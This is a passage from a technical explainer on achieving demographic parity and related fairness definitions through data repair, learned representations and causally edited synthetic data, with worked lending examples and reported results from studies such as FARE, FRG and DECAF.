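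Whether such a system satisfies fairness through unawareness depends on if the repair step counts as part of it. The predictor alone satisfies the definition because its only inputs are the repaired features. The complete system does not, since it uses A to repair the features, and changing A while holding the original features fixed can change the prediction. The section below on US lending and hiring rules discusses whether using A for the repair is lawful.

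This also limits what a data owner can achieve by publishing repaired data. If a lender trains a model on the repaired data but applies it to new applicants' unrepaired records, the gap of 0.6 returns. To prevent this, the owner has to supply the repair procedure with the data, and the lender has to ask every applicant for their group and apply the procedure correctly.

Many organisations do not know which group each person belongs to. *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (Zhou and Mareček, 2023) therefore applies the same transformation to everyone. Designing it requires only the distribution of the features in each group of the wider population, which could come from a census. The method assumes that the people in the data are a representative sample of that population, and it handles one protected attribute with two values.

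Such a transformation has less room to preserve information. In the lending example, it would have to change northerners from both groups in the same way, so it could make the groups look alike only by making northerners and southerners indistinguishable. The lender would then have to choose at random, with an accuracy of 50%. More features can help. If the records also contained the steady employment column from the earlier example, which is unrelated to group and location, the transformation could keep that column and erase only location.

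Adding random noise to everyone's features also hides the group, without reading A. Farokhi proves that if the noise gives each person's record differential privacy with a privacy budget of ε, the statistical distance between the groups is at most 1 − e^(−ε). With a budget of 0.1, no predictor can have a parity gap above 0.095. But the same limit applies to any two sets of people, so the lender's approval rates for those who will repay and those who will not could also differ by at most 9.5 percentage points, and its decisions would be little better than chance.

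## One representation for many later tasks

Data repair changes the values in a table's columns, whereas a learned representation replaces the columns. An algorithm turns each person's record into a list of numbers that should contain as much information as possible about the person but none about their group. The data's owner publishes only these numbers, and anyone can then train a model on them for any purpose.

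*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) proposes that an impartial party, such as a regulator, build the representation and that vendors, such as banks, use it to make decisions in their own interest. The vendors could keep their usual methods, because the representation would "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier".

### Prototypes that hide the group

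Their method describes people by how closely they resemble a small number of prototypes, which are invented typical people. Each prototype v_k is a list of feature values. A person with features x belongs to prototype k with probability

m_k(x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ exp(−d(x, v_j))

where d is a distance and the sum runs over all prototypes j. The closer someone is to a prototype, the higher the probability. A computer then adjusts the prototypes to minimise a weighted sum of three penalties:

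- The parity penalty is Σ |average of m_k in group 1 − average of m_k in group 0|, summed over the prototypes. It is zero when both groups use every prototype equally often.
- The reconstruction penalty measures how much of the record is lost. It is the squared difference between x and Σ m_k(x) v_k, the record one would rebuild from the probabilities.
- The prediction penalty measures how badly the score Σ m_k(x) w_k predicts the label Y. Each w_k is a number between 0 and 1 that the computer learns along with the prototypes.

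Zemel and colleagues tested the method on the German credit data, the Adult dataset and the records of 147,473 patients, where the task was to predict whether a patient would be hospitalized. They compared it with massaging and with a model trained with a penalty for dependence on the protected attribute. Their method achieved very small parity gaps on all three datasets and kept accuracy fairly high. On the Adult dataset, men's and women's average probabilities of belonging to any one prototype differed by at most 0.0027.

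They also tried the representation on a second task. They removed age from the Adult dataset, built a representation with income as the label, and trained a linear model on that representation to predict age. Its accuracy was less than 7% lower than that of a linear model trained on the original features, and its parity gap was more than 97% smaller.

The strength of the guarantee depends on what the vendor receives. Suppose there are two prototypes. Everyone in group 1 has a 50% chance of belonging to each. In group 0, half of the people have a 90% chance of belonging to the first prototype, and the other half have a 10% chance. Both groups average 50%, so the parity penalty is zero. If the owner uses each person's probabilities to draw one prototype at random and publishes only that prototype, it is independent of A, and every predictor trained on it satisfies demographic parity. But if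 the owner publishes the probabilities, a vendor can approve everyone whose probability for the first prototype exceeds 80%, which approves half of group 0 and nobody in group 1.

In the age experiment, the linear model received the probabilities. Zemel and colleagues prove parity only in the groups' average scores, and only for scores that are weighted sums of these probabilities. The groups' approval rates can still differ once a vendor applies a cut-off.

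Computing a new person's representation also requires their group, as feature repair does, because the distance d uses feature weights that differ between the groups. On the Adult dataset, the weights differed most for the feature "never married", which had a larger weight for women than for men.

### Training against an adversary

Later methods replace the parity penalty with an adversary, a model trained to predict A from the representation. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) describes a well-known example. One neural network, the encoder, produces the representation T, and another predicts the label from T. The developer trains both together with the adversary, adjusting the encoder so that the label is easy to predict from T and A is hard to predict. As the adversary improves, the encoder has to make A harder to predict.

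Checking the representation with an adversary works like Feldman and colleagues' certificate and has the same weakness, since the adversary may not be the best possible predictor of A. If its balanced error rate is 0.48, its own guesses have a parity gap of 0.04, but another predictor may have a much larger gap. Training can make this problem worse, because the encoder gets the same reward for storing information about A in a form this adversary cannot detect as for removing it.

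*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies in which adversarial methods made representations look considerably fairer than they were. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025), Luo, Wang and colleagues set limits on the parity gap and tested six existing methods. Four of them, including the 2018 method, could meet the limits on the tuning data but often exceeded them on new data, even when the task stayed the same. Failures were more frequent when the researchers used the representations to predict the protected attribute itself.

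### Erasing what a linear model can find

Concept erasure, a related technique from language model research, removes a concept such as gender from the numbers a model computes internally. LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) does this with a formula instead of an adversary. It makes the smallest change to the features, measured by average squared distance, that gives both groups the same average for every feature. Any weighted sum of the features then also has the same average in both groups, so a linear model trained in the usual way to predict A does no better than one that ignores the features.

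LEACE applies the same formula to everyone, so its user needs to know people's groups only when designing the formula. In the lending example, it therefore has the same effect as the group-blind repair described earlier, erasing location and keeping only columns unrelated to the group.

The guarantee covers only linear models. In the eight-person population of Lechner and colleagues, two answers always agree in one group and always differ in the other, but their averages are the same in both groups. LEACE therefore changes nothing, and the largest possible parity gap is still 1. Adding a cut-off to a linear score can also produce a gap. If a lender counts the "yes" answers and approves people with two, it approves half of one group and nobody in the other. The prototype probabilities had the same weakness, because the parity penalty equalises only averages.

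### Representations with a certificate

Jovanović and colleagues wanted a guarantee that covers every predictor and that the data's owner can compute from a finite sample. Their method, FARE, restricts the representation to a limited number of values. A decision tree sorts people into cells by their features, and everyone in a cell receives the same representation. In one example with six cells, one contains everyone over 24 who has at least a bachelor's degree and works in management, business or science. The splits are chosen partly to separate positive from negative labels and partly to keep the groups evenly mixed within each cell.

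Because there are few cells, the owner can count how many members of each group fall into each one. If the counts covered the whole population, the total variation formula would give the largest possible parity gap. But they come from a sample, so FARE adds a margin for chance to each cell and to the total. This gives a certificate that, with 95% confidence, no predictor trained on the representation has a parity gap above the stated value. Using more cells preserves more information but leaves fewer people in each, which weakens the certificate.

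On a version of the patient data, with people under and over 60 as the two groups, a predictor trained on one FARE representation had an accuracy of 79.3% and a parity gap of 0.262, with a certificate of 0.391. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other predictors on the same representation, half for accuracy and half to be as unfair as possible. All 24 had gaps below the certificate, but some of the accurate ones had larger gaps than the original predictor, which shows the risk of testing a representation with only one type of model.

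That certificate still permits a large disparity. For each of five other prediction tasks on the patient data, FARE found a representation with a measured gap of at most 0.05, but the certificates allowed gaps of 0.12 to 0.57. Larger datasets give tighter certificates. FARE took three seconds on census data from California, while four competing methods took between 19 and 57 minutes.

Luo and colleagues let the owner choose the limit in advance. The owner specifies the largest acceptable parity gap and an acceptable risk of exceeding it, such as 10%. Their method, FRG, then proceeds in three steps:

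1. It uses most of the data to build a representation that seems likely to meet the limit.
2. It trains a separate adversary to predict A from the finished representation.
3. It measures the adversary's parity gap on data that it has held back, and adds a margin for chance. If the total is within the limit, it releases the representation. Otherwise it reports that it has found no solution.

FRG does not try again after a failure, since a representation that passed only at the tenth attempt might have passed by luck. The adversary's guesses serve as a worst case because, for yes-or-no predictions,

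parity gap = |Cov(Ŷ, A)| / Var(A)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities vary together, and Var is the variance. Predicting A as well as possible in this sense is therefore the same as producing the largest possible gap.

In experiments on three datasets, each repeated with 20 training samples, FRG stayed within the limit at least 90% of the time and almost always found a solution. FARE also kept to the limits reliably, but its certificates were often several times larger than the limit, and its predictors tended to be less accurate. However, FRG's guarantee depends on the stronger assumption that the adversary is the best possible one. In practice, Luo and colleagues train an adversary and assume it is close to the best. FRG's encoder also uses A as an input, whereas FARE's tree uses only the other features, so a bank could apply FARE to new applicants without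 asking about their group.

### The least number of errors under parity

When base rates differ between two groups, any predictor that uses only a representation that perfectly hides group membership must make some errors. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that if a predictor satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

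For group a, let p_a be the base rate, r_a the approval rate and e_a the error rate. A lender can make two kinds of error. Let b_a be the share of the group that would repay but is refused, and c_a the share that would not repay but is approved. Then

e_a = b_a + c_a and r_a = p_a − b_a + c_a

The approval rate therefore differs from the base rate by |b_a − c_a|, which cannot exceed b_a + c_a. In other words, |p_a − r_a| ≤ e_a. To get from one group's base rate to the other's, one can go through the two approval rates:

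|p₁ − p₀| ≤ |p₁ − r₁| + |r₁ − r₀| + |r₀ − p₀| ≤ e₁ + parity gap + e₀

Rearranging gives

e₁ + e₀ ≥ |p₁ − p₀| − parity gap

and under demographic parity the last term is zero. The proof uses only the decisions and the true labels, so the bound applies equally to repaired features, learned representations and decisions that someone adjusts afterwards. It also applies to each task separately. A representation that hides sex may force many errors in predicting income and none in predicting something equally common among men and women.

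With base rates of 65% and 35%, the error rates must add up to at least 30%. A lender who knew exactly who would repay could reach this minimum in several ways:

| Share approved in each group | Error rate in group 1 | Error rate in group 0 | Overall error if group 0 is half of applicants | Overall error if group 0 is a tenth of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 30% | 0% | 15% | 27% |
| 50% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
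| 65% | 0% | 30% | 15% | 3% |

The bound sets a minimum for the sum of the two error rates, so at least one group must have an error rate of 15% or more. It does not determine how the errors divide between the groups. If group 0 is a small minority, a lender who cares only about overall accuracy will approve 65% of each group. All the errors are then in group 0, where 30% of applicants receive loans they will not repay. Zhao and Gordon point out that the overall error can look small in such cases.

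Real lenders do worse than the bound because they cannot foresee who will repay. The repair of recorded locations described earlier raises the north rule's error rate from 25% to 40% in each group. The two rates then sum to 80%, far above the minimum of 30%.

Zhao and Gordon tested their result on the Adult dataset, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes, a difference of 0.197. They trained a neural network to predict income alongside an adversary, a model trained to predict sex from the network's last hidden layer. They varied how much weight the network's training gave to preventing the adversary from predicting sex. The last column of the table shows their bound for each row.

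| Weight on hiding sex | Overall error | Parity gap | Sum of the groups' error rates | Smallest possible sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 0.190 | 0.278 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.169 |

Up to a weight of 5, the network lost less than one percentage point of accuracy while the parity gap shrank by more than 80%. Increasing the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and hardly reduced the gap further. The actual errors were well above the minimum throughout, so the bound can be used to explain why some loss is unavoidable but not to predict its size. These gaps are for the network's own predictions, and another predictor trained on the same representation could have a larger gap.

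They also prove that making the groups' features alike helps to equalise their error rates, provided the labels contain little noise and the best rule is similar for both groups. On the Adult dataset, the difference between men's and women's error rates fell only slightly, from 0.115 without the adversary to 0.112 with the highest weight.

### A population that defeats any representation

All these guarantees apply to the population on which the owner built or tested the representation. Lechner and colleagues prove that no useful representation can guarantee demographic parity for every population. For any rule that approves some people and refuses others, and any division of people into two groups, there is a population in which the rule's parity gap exceeds 0.9.

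The proof starts with one person whom the rule approves and one whom it refuses. If both belong to the same group, we pick anyone from the other group and replace whichever of the first two received the same decision as this third person. This leaves two people from different groups who receive different decisions. In a population where half of the people are exactly like one of them and half are exactly like the other, the rule approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other, so the gap is 1.

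For the north rule, one such population has all of group 1 living in the north and all of group 0 in the south. Only a representation that gives everyone the same value avoids the problem, and it is useless for prediction.

This is consistent with the earlier proof that every predictor from T satisfies demographic parity if T ⊥ A. In that proof, the owner designs T for a fixed population, whereas Lechner and colleagues fix the representation and the rule before choosing a population in which the rule fails. They acknowledge that parity is achievable when the designer knows the population, and say that most papers with positive results assume such knowledge without stating it. Because parity depends on the population, van Breugel and colleagues define the fairness of synthetic data relative to a named population.

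Lechner and colleagues nevertheless call the search for generally fair representations "basically a futile effort", because populations rarely stay the same. Applicants differ between universities, between courses and from year to year, and a bank's applicants differ between branches and between loan sizes. This is a reasonable objection to promising a representation for all purposes. But the proof uses an extreme population with only two kinds of people, and smaller changes do less damage. If the statistical distance between a group's old and new features is δ, no rule's approval rate for that group can change by more than δ. The parity gap can therefore grow by at most δ₁ + δ₀, the sum for the two groups, so an owner who expects only small changes can still promise a small gap.

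Lechner and colleagues prove a further limit for equalized odds that applies even if the population never changes. Suppose two tasks have labels that are neither identical nor opposite, and base rates differ between the groups for at least one task. Then no representation can allow perfect predictions for both tasks and also guarantee equalized odds for both. Demographic parity has no such conflict between tasks.

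### Changes that break parity and changes that do not

Lechner and colleagues illustrate their result with a representation designed using data on 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another. A bank branch then uses it for 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. They argue that parity at the branch depends on the ratio of 80 to 37, which the designer could not have known.

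But a change in group sizes does no harm by itself, because demographic parity compares approval rates, which do not depend on how many people belong to each group. If the branch's applicants resemble the rest of their group, a rule that approves half of each group in the original data will on average approve 40 of the 80 applicants in one group and 18.5 of the 37 in the other. With so few applicants, chance alone would put the two approval rates about eight percentage points apart on average, but this would also happen if the groups had their original proportions.

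Parity fails when the mix of people within a group changes. In the repaired lending data, the owner had recorded 30 of the 80 northerners in group 1 as southerners, so that half of each group appeared to live in the north. Suppose that at a new branch only 60% of group 1 lives in the north, and that group 0 is unchanged. The same procedure leaves five eighths of group 1's northerners recorded as northerners, or 37.5% of the group. The north rule then approves 37.5% of group 1 and 50% of group 0, a parity gap of 0.125. The theorem is sound because its population changes the mix within each group. The flaw is only in the illustration with 80 and 37 applicants, which doesn't change that mix.

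In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) study what happens when base rates change. In their example, a hospital trained a model in 2019 to predict a disease that by 2023 had become more common in one group but not in another. They assume that within each group, patients with the disease have the same features as before, as do patients without it, and only the proportions of the two have changed.

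In lending terms, let t_a be the approval rate among people in group a who would repay, and u_a the rate among those who would not. Under this assumption, t_a and u_a stay the same for any fixed rule. By the formula used earlier for equalized odds, the group's overall approval rate is

r_a = u_a + (t_a − u_a) p_a

so it changes with the base rate p_a. Suppose that demographic parity holds both before the change and after it, when the base rates are p₁′ and p₀′. Writing r₁ = r₀ for both dates and subtracting one equation from the other gives

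(t₁ − u₁)(p₁′ − p₁) = (t₀ − u₀)(p₀′ − p₀)

This holds if t_a equals u_a in both groups, meaning that decisions are unrelated to repayment. Otherwise the two base rates must change in exactly the right proportion. If only group 1's base rate changes, t₁ must equal u₁, so decisions about that group must be unrelated to repayment. Asiaee and Aryan conclude that a useful classifier will generally lose parity when base rates shift. Equalized odds still holds after the same shift, because it compares only t₁ with t₀ and u₁ with u₀.

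When base rates change, the gap grows more for a rule that better separates people who will repay from those who will not. With the repaired lending data, t_a − u_a is only 0.22 in both groups. If group 1's base rate fell from 65% to 45% and group 0's stayed the same, the gap would rise from zero to 0.044. For a much more accurate rule with t_a − u_a = 0.8, it would rise to 0.16.

This also qualifies Luo and colleagues' remark that FRG can cope with changes in the labels because its guarantee does not involve them. The remark is true if only the labels change, but in the situation Asiaee and Aryan describe, the features change too, because a group with fewer people who repay also has fewer people with the features typical of those who do.

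Asiaee and Aryan propose restoring parity with unlabelled data from the new population. Their method estimates the new base rates, updates the predictions to match and chooses a new cut-off for each group. In a simulation, they swapped the two groups' base rates of 30% and 50%. The unadjusted classifier then had a parity gap of 0.106. Choosing new cut-offs without updating the predictions reduced the gap to 0.023, and the full method reduced it to 0.020, so nearly all of the improvement came from the cut-offs. Accuracy fell from 82.7% to about 81%, and the equalized odds gap rose from 0.029 to about 0.15.

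Separate cut-offs, like other adjustments to finished decisions, give up fairness through unawareness, and the data owner does not control them. The owner can instead rebuild the representation when the population changes. Because demographic parity does not involve Y, the owner can restore it using a new sample of applicants with their features and groups, without waiting to see who repays. Every vendor would then have to retrain its models on the new version.

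## Synthetic data with chosen causal links removed

A bank that uses a learned representation works with lists of numbers whose meaning it may not know, and it has to convert every new applicant's record into the same form. Synthetic data avoid both problems. The owner of the real records trains a program, called a generator, on them and publishes artificial records with the same columns. The bank can train a model on the artificial records and apply it to real applicants without converting their records.

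Feature repair and learned representations secure demographic parity by making the model's inputs independent of A. A model trained on the synthetic data instead takes applicants' original features as inputs, and some of these depend on A whatever the synthetic records look like. The data owner therefore has to publish data in which those features do not help predict the label.

### Judging synthetic data on real people

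*FairGAN* (Xu and Zhang, 2018) showed that testing a model on synthetic records can greatly understate its parity gap on real people. Xu and Zhang generated an artificial version of the Adult dataset in which features and incomes resembled the real ones but sex was random. A linear model trained on these data, without sex as an input, had a parity gap of only 0.002 on other synthetic records but 0.158 on real people.

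FairGAN generates data whose features and labels look alike in both groups, and it lowered the gap on real people to 0.046. This result isn't guaranteed, because real applicants' features still differ between the groups. *Fair Synthetic Data Does Not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models* (Eitan, Cavaglione and colleagues, 2022) tested TabFairGAN, a generator with a penalty for unequal rates of positive labels between groups. At most settings, models trained on its output were still unfair on real data.

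Van Breugel and colleagues avoid the problem by using the definition of a fair dataset given earlier, which requires the most accurate predictor trained on the synthetic data to be fair in the deployment population. In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) instead ask that synthetic data be equally faithful to every group, a criterion that a perfect copy of a biased dataset would meet.

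### Causal graphs and d-separation

To work out which features a predictor will use, van Breugel and colleagues start from a causal graph. Each column of the table is a point in the graph, and an arrow leads from each cause to its direct effects. The arrows never form a loop. The causes with an arrow into a column are its parents, and the probability of a whole record is the product of one factor per column:

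P(record) = Π P(column | its parents)

The lending example with staff scores can serve as an illustration. Suppose that Y is the staff's past decision, and that it depends on the applicant's location, steady employment and group. The graph has four arrows:

- A → location
- location → Y
- job → Y
- A → Y

Information can travel along a path in the graph in either direction, but not along every path. It passes through a chain, such as A → location → Y, or a common cause unless we already know the value in the middle. It passes through a common effect, such as A → Y ← job, only if we know Y or something that Y influences. For example, if we know that the staff approved someone without a job, that person is more likely to belong to the favoured group.

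Two columns are d-separated if every path between them is closed. In this graph, A and job are d-separated because Y, a common effect, closes both paths between them, but A and location are not d-separated. *PreFair* (Pujol, Gilad and Machanavajjhala, 2022) calls data Markov compatible with a graph if d-separation in the graph always implies independence in the data. Any data that follow the product formula have this property.

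### Which links to cut

The Markov boundary of Y is the smallest set of columns that makes all the others useless for predicting Y, so the most accurate predictor needs only these columns. In a causal graph, the boundary normally consists of Y's parents, its direct effects, and the other parents of those effects.

Van Breugel and colleagues use this to state a condition for fairness. Take the Markov boundary of Y in the synthetic data's graph. If every column in it is d-separated from A given R in the real population's graph, the synthetic data satisfy conditional parity with explanatory features R. The proof has three steps:

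1. The most accurate predictor trained on the synthetic data is a function of the boundary columns alone.
2. Among real people, these columns are jointly independent of A given R, because they are d-separated from it.
3. By the proof given earlier for independent features, any prediction from them is also independent of A given R.

With R empty, the condition secures demographic parity. For fairness through unawareness, it is enough that A is not in the boundary. The owner can therefore meet each definition by cutting certain links in the synthetic data's graph:

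| Definition | Links to cut |
|---|---|
| Fairness through unawareness | Any link between A and Y, and, for each shared effect of A and Y, the link from one of them to it |
| Demographic parity | The link between Y and every boundary column that is not d-separated from A |
| Conditional parity | The link between Y and every boundary column that is not d-separated from A given R |

To see what the cuts do, suppose that the chance of a positive decision by the staff was

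0.05 + 0.4 × north + 0.3 × job + 0.2 × A

where "job" is 1 for people with steady employment. As before, 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 live in the north, and half of the people in each group and each part of the city have a steady job. The average score at each location is then the same as in the earlier example. When the owner cuts a link, the generator replaces the missing cause with a random value from that column, which on average contributes half of the cause's weight.

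| Cut | Chance of a positive label | Whom the most accurate rule approves | Parity gap among real applicants | Agreement with the staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 + 0.4 × north + 0.3 × job + 0.2 × A | Group 1, except southerners without a job; in group 0, only northerners with a job | 0.8 | 77% |
| A → Y | 0.15 + 0.4 × north + 0.3 × job | Northerners | 0.6 | 76% |
| A → Y and location → Y | 0.35 + 0.3 × job | People with a job | 0 | 65% |

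Cutting only A → Y achieves fairness through unawareness, and also conditional parity if location is the explanatory feature. Demographic parity requires cutting location → Y as well. The job column can stay because it is d-separated from A. All three versions change only the label, so the synthetic applicants of group 1 still live mostly in the north.

To illustrate the rule about shared effects, suppose Y is now repayment, half of each group repays, and there is no arrow between A and Y. The table also contains a credit rating. The agency gives a good rating to 80% of the repayers in group 1, 20% of the repayers in group 0 and nobody else. Among people without a good rating, 17% of group 1 would repay, compared with 44% of group 0, so an accurate predictor that is given the rating will also use A.

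If the owner cuts either arrow into the rating, a predictor no longer needs A. If the owner cuts A → rating, the predictor will still approve people with good ratings, who make up 40% of real applicants in group 1 and 10% in group 0. Cutting Y → rating removes this gap because the rating becomes useless for predicting repayment. Fairness through unawareness allows either cut, but demographic parity requires cutting Y → rating.

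### Why checking one column at a time is enough in a graph

The condition requires the owner to check each boundary column separately. This may seem to repeat the mistake of repairing features one at a time, because in the eight-person population of Lechner and colleagues, two answers reveal the group only in combination.

D-separation is a property of paths, and any path from A to a set of columns has to end at one of them. If every path from A to each column is closed, no open path leads to the set, and Markov compatibility then makes the whole set independent of A. Statistical independence lacks this property, so A can be independent of each column separately and still depend on the columns taken together.

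A correct graph of the eight-person population must therefore contain a link that the pairwise statistics do not show. In one such graph, A and the first answer both have arrows to the second answer, since group and first answer together determine it. The owner would see that the second answer isn't d-separated from A and cut its link to Y. The first answer's link to Y can stay, because that answer alone reveals nothing about the group.

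But an owner who builds the graph by testing pairs of columns for correlation will find no link to A. The data are unfaithful to the correct graph, meaning they contain an independence without a matching d-separation. Many methods for learning graphs from data assume faithfulness, which rules out such coincidences.

### A generator with one network per column

Van Breugel and colleagues built a generator, also called DECAF, that can remove chosen causal links. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two neural networks compete during training. One, the generator, produces artificial records, and the other, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to make its records more realistic.

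In an ordinary GAN, one network produces the whole record at once, so it has no separate link to cut. DECAF has a small sub-network for each column, whose only inputs are the column's parents in the graph and random noise. DECAF fills in each record in causal order. In the lending example, it would produce A and job first, then location from A, and finally Y from A, location and job.

The owner trains DECAF on the biased data without cutting any causal links. To cut A → Y afterwards, the owner gives the sub-network for Y a surrogate value, drawn independently of the rest of the record, in place of the record's own A. The sub-network for location still receives the record's own A. Because the cuts happen only during generation, the owner can train DECAF once and then publish different versions of the synthetic data for different fairness definitions.

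Replacing A by a random value has almost the same effect as the insurers' method of fixed probabilities. With P′ for probabilities in the synthetic data, the cut A → Y gives

P′(Y | location, job) = Σ P(Y | location, job, A = a) × P(A = a)

with the sum running over the groups a. This is why the cut can do more than deletion: location does not absorb part of A's effect, so the difference between the groups' average scores falls to 0.24 instead of 0.312.

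The choice of surrogate greatly affects the number of loans and can also change the gap between groups. If the owner uses the value 1 for everyone instead of drawing it at random, the chance of a positive label becomes 0.25 + 0.4 × north + 0.3 × job, so the most accurate rule also approves southerners with a job. It approves 90% of group 1 and 60% of group 0, a gap of 0.3 instead of 0.6. A fixed value of 0 also gives a gap of 0.3, but with approval rates of 40% and 10%. All three versions meet fairness through unawareness.

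Surrogates can also produce combinations that never occur in the training data. In the Adult dataset, one column records whether someone is a husband or a wife. If the sub-network for income uses both this column and sex, it may have to predict the income of a female husband after the cut. That prediction is an extrapolation that can't be checked against real records.

Two related methods aim at a form of conditional parity in which the protected attribute A may influence the outcome only through features the owner considers admissible. PreFair (Pujol and colleagues) generates differentially private data from a graph in which every path from A to the outcome passes through an admissible feature. *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) adds and removes rows of an existing table, and the owner has to list the admissible features but doesn't have to supply a full causal graph.

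### DECAF's results on income and credit data

Van Breugel and colleagues tested DECAF on the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute and a causal graph from earlier research. They trained a neural network on each synthetic dataset to predict income, then evaluated it on the original data using the AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen person with a high income a higher score than a randomly chosen person without a high income. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The column "use of sex" shows how much predictions change when only the person's sex changes.

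| Training data | AUC | Use of sex | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.807 | 0.116 | 0.180 |
| DECAF, no cut | 0.781 | 0.152 | 0.198 |
| DECAF, unawareness cut | 0.765 | 0.004 | 0.054 |
| DECAF, conditional parity cut | 0.769 | 0.003 | 0.039 |
| DECAF, parity cut | 0.672 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The parity cut nearly eliminated the gap but also reduced the model's advantage over guessing by more than two fifths. Some loss is unavoidable because the test labels contain the disparity that the cut removes.

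More surprisingly, the unawareness cut left a gap of only 0.054, although the proxies for sex were still linked to income. Van Breugel and colleagues also ran ordinary generators on data from which they had deleted sex. This secures unawareness, but the proxies can still stand in for sex. Xu and Zhang's experiments show that deletion alone may achieve little. Without sex as an input, a linear model trained on real Adult records had a gap of 0.178, and one trained on an ordinary GAN's output had a gap of 0.171.

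Surrogates can narrow the gap more than deletion does, as the lending example shows, but the size of the improvement depends on how much of the link between sex and income the graph treats as direct. The figure of 0.054 therefore depends partly on the choice of graph.

In a second experiment, the researchers added discrimination to a dataset of credit applications by changing approvals to refusals, with a certain probability, for members of one ethnic group. This created a direct link from ethnicity to approval. Without a cut, DECAF reproduced the added discrimination, and models trained on its output became less fair and less accurate as the researchers raised the probability. With the unawareness or parity cut, DECAF removed the discrimination about as well as FairGAN and produced more realistic records. This test favours the method because the researchers knew exactly which link carried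 the discrimination.

*[Re] Replication Study of DECAF* describes an attempt to repeat both experiments. The published code was incomplete, so the replicators had to rewrite or add large parts. They reproduced most of the figures for usefulness on the Adult dataset. The fairness results generally showed the same trends, but the numbers were not comparable. They could not reproduce the credit experiment, though they had changed its set-up considerably.

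### A test with nine generators

DECAF is a single GAN with no privacy protection, and organisations that publish synthetic data increasingly use other generators. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, a paper from September, added the three cuts to nine generators of three kinds:

- Three marginals-based generators count how often pairs of values occur together, add noise to the counts for privacy, and produce records that match them. The pairs they choose to count form a graph without arrows.
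- Four causal GANs include DECAF itself and variants of it.
- Two causal diffusion generators also have one network per column, but each network learns to recover real values from noisy ones.

The experiments used the Adult and COMPAS datasets, with three choices of protected and admissible features for each. There were 2,520 runs in total, covering five random seeds, three privacy budgets for the six private generators, and comparison runs with no causal links removed. Each run trained a model on the synthetic data and tested it on real records not used to train the generator. If there were several protected attributes, such as sex and race, the results show the largest parity gap.

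The next table shows the averages for each kind of generator, with a privacy budget of 10 for the private ones. It leaves out cases where the model had an AUC of 0.6 or less even with no causal links cut, because when a generator fails to reproduce the label, its data has hardly any disparity to remove.

| Generators | Cut | Gap, Adult | AUC, Adult | Gap, COMPAS | AUC, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
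| Marginals-based | None | 0.210 | 0.794 | 0.234 | 0.662 |
| | Unawareness | 0.192 | 0.795 | 0.192 | 0.666 |
| | Conditional parity | 0.125 | 0.737 | 0.178 | 0.644 |
| | Parity | 0.103 | 0.640 | 0.168 | 0.626 |
| Causal GAN | None | 0.164 | 0.770 | 0.254 | 0.653 |
| | Unawareness | 0.144 | 0.762 | 0.216 | 0.649 |
| | Conditional parity | 0.036 | 0.612 | 0.219 | 0.620 |
| | Parity | 0.018 | 0.535 | 0.160 | 0.554 |
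| Causal diffusion | None | 0.159 | 0.805 | 0.218 | 0.647 |
| | Unawareness | 0.159 | 0.805 | 0.156 | 0.633 |
| | Conditional parity | 0.039 | 0.622 | 0.159 | 0.601 |
| | Parity | 0.025 | 0.493 | 0.137 | 0.515 |

The parity cut reduced the gap for every kind of generator on both datasets, so the idea does not depend on DECAF's design. Privacy made little difference. After the conditional parity cut, the private generators' average gap was between 0.09 and 0.13 at every privacy budget.

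On the Adult dataset, the unawareness cut changed the gap by at most 0.02 on average, far less than in the original DECAF experiment. The graphs may explain part of the difference, since Golob and colleagues drew their own graph for the GANs and diffusion generators. The marginals-based generators often had no direct link to cut. In 15 comparisons the researchers examined on Adult, the generator had not linked the protected attribute directly to income.

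They conclude that causal diffusion produces the fairest data, because its gaps after the parity and conditional parity cuts are the smallest when averaged over both datasets. But on the Adult dataset, the parity cut lowers the AUC from 0.805 to 0.493 for diffusion and from 0.770 to 0.535 for causal GANs. The groups receive positive predictions at nearly equal rates because the predictions are close to random, and random assignment would equalize the rates as well without any data.

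According to the paper's summary, a cut lowers AUC by 0.07 to 0.15 on average, but these averages cover both datasets and all generators. The drop can be much larger in individual cases, such as the 0.312 that diffusion loses under the parity cut on the Adult dataset. The researchers also report that the cuts hardly affect how closely the synthetic data resemble the real data. Their measure averages over all pairs of columns, most of which do not include income, so it can stay almost the same while income becomes unpredictable.

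The method makes a large loss likely because the parity cut discards a feature completely if it depends on A at all. In the Adult data, most of the useful features, such as occupation and working hours, differ between men and women. Feature repair keeps the differences within each group. In the original lending example, repair left an accuracy of 60%, whereas cutting location → Y leaves 50%, which is no better than guessing.

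The conditional parity cut is a better compromise on the Adult dataset. With marginals-based generators, it removed 41% of the gap and lowered AUC by 0.057. With the other two kinds of generator, it removed over three quarters of the gap but lowered AUC by between 0.15 and 0.19.

### Why gaps remained on COMPAS

On the COMPAS dataset, gaps of 0.137 to 0.168 remained after the parity cut. With the diffusion generators, the model was then barely better than guessing and still favoured one group. This may be partly because the cuts in this study are narrower than those van Breugel and colleagues prove sufficient.

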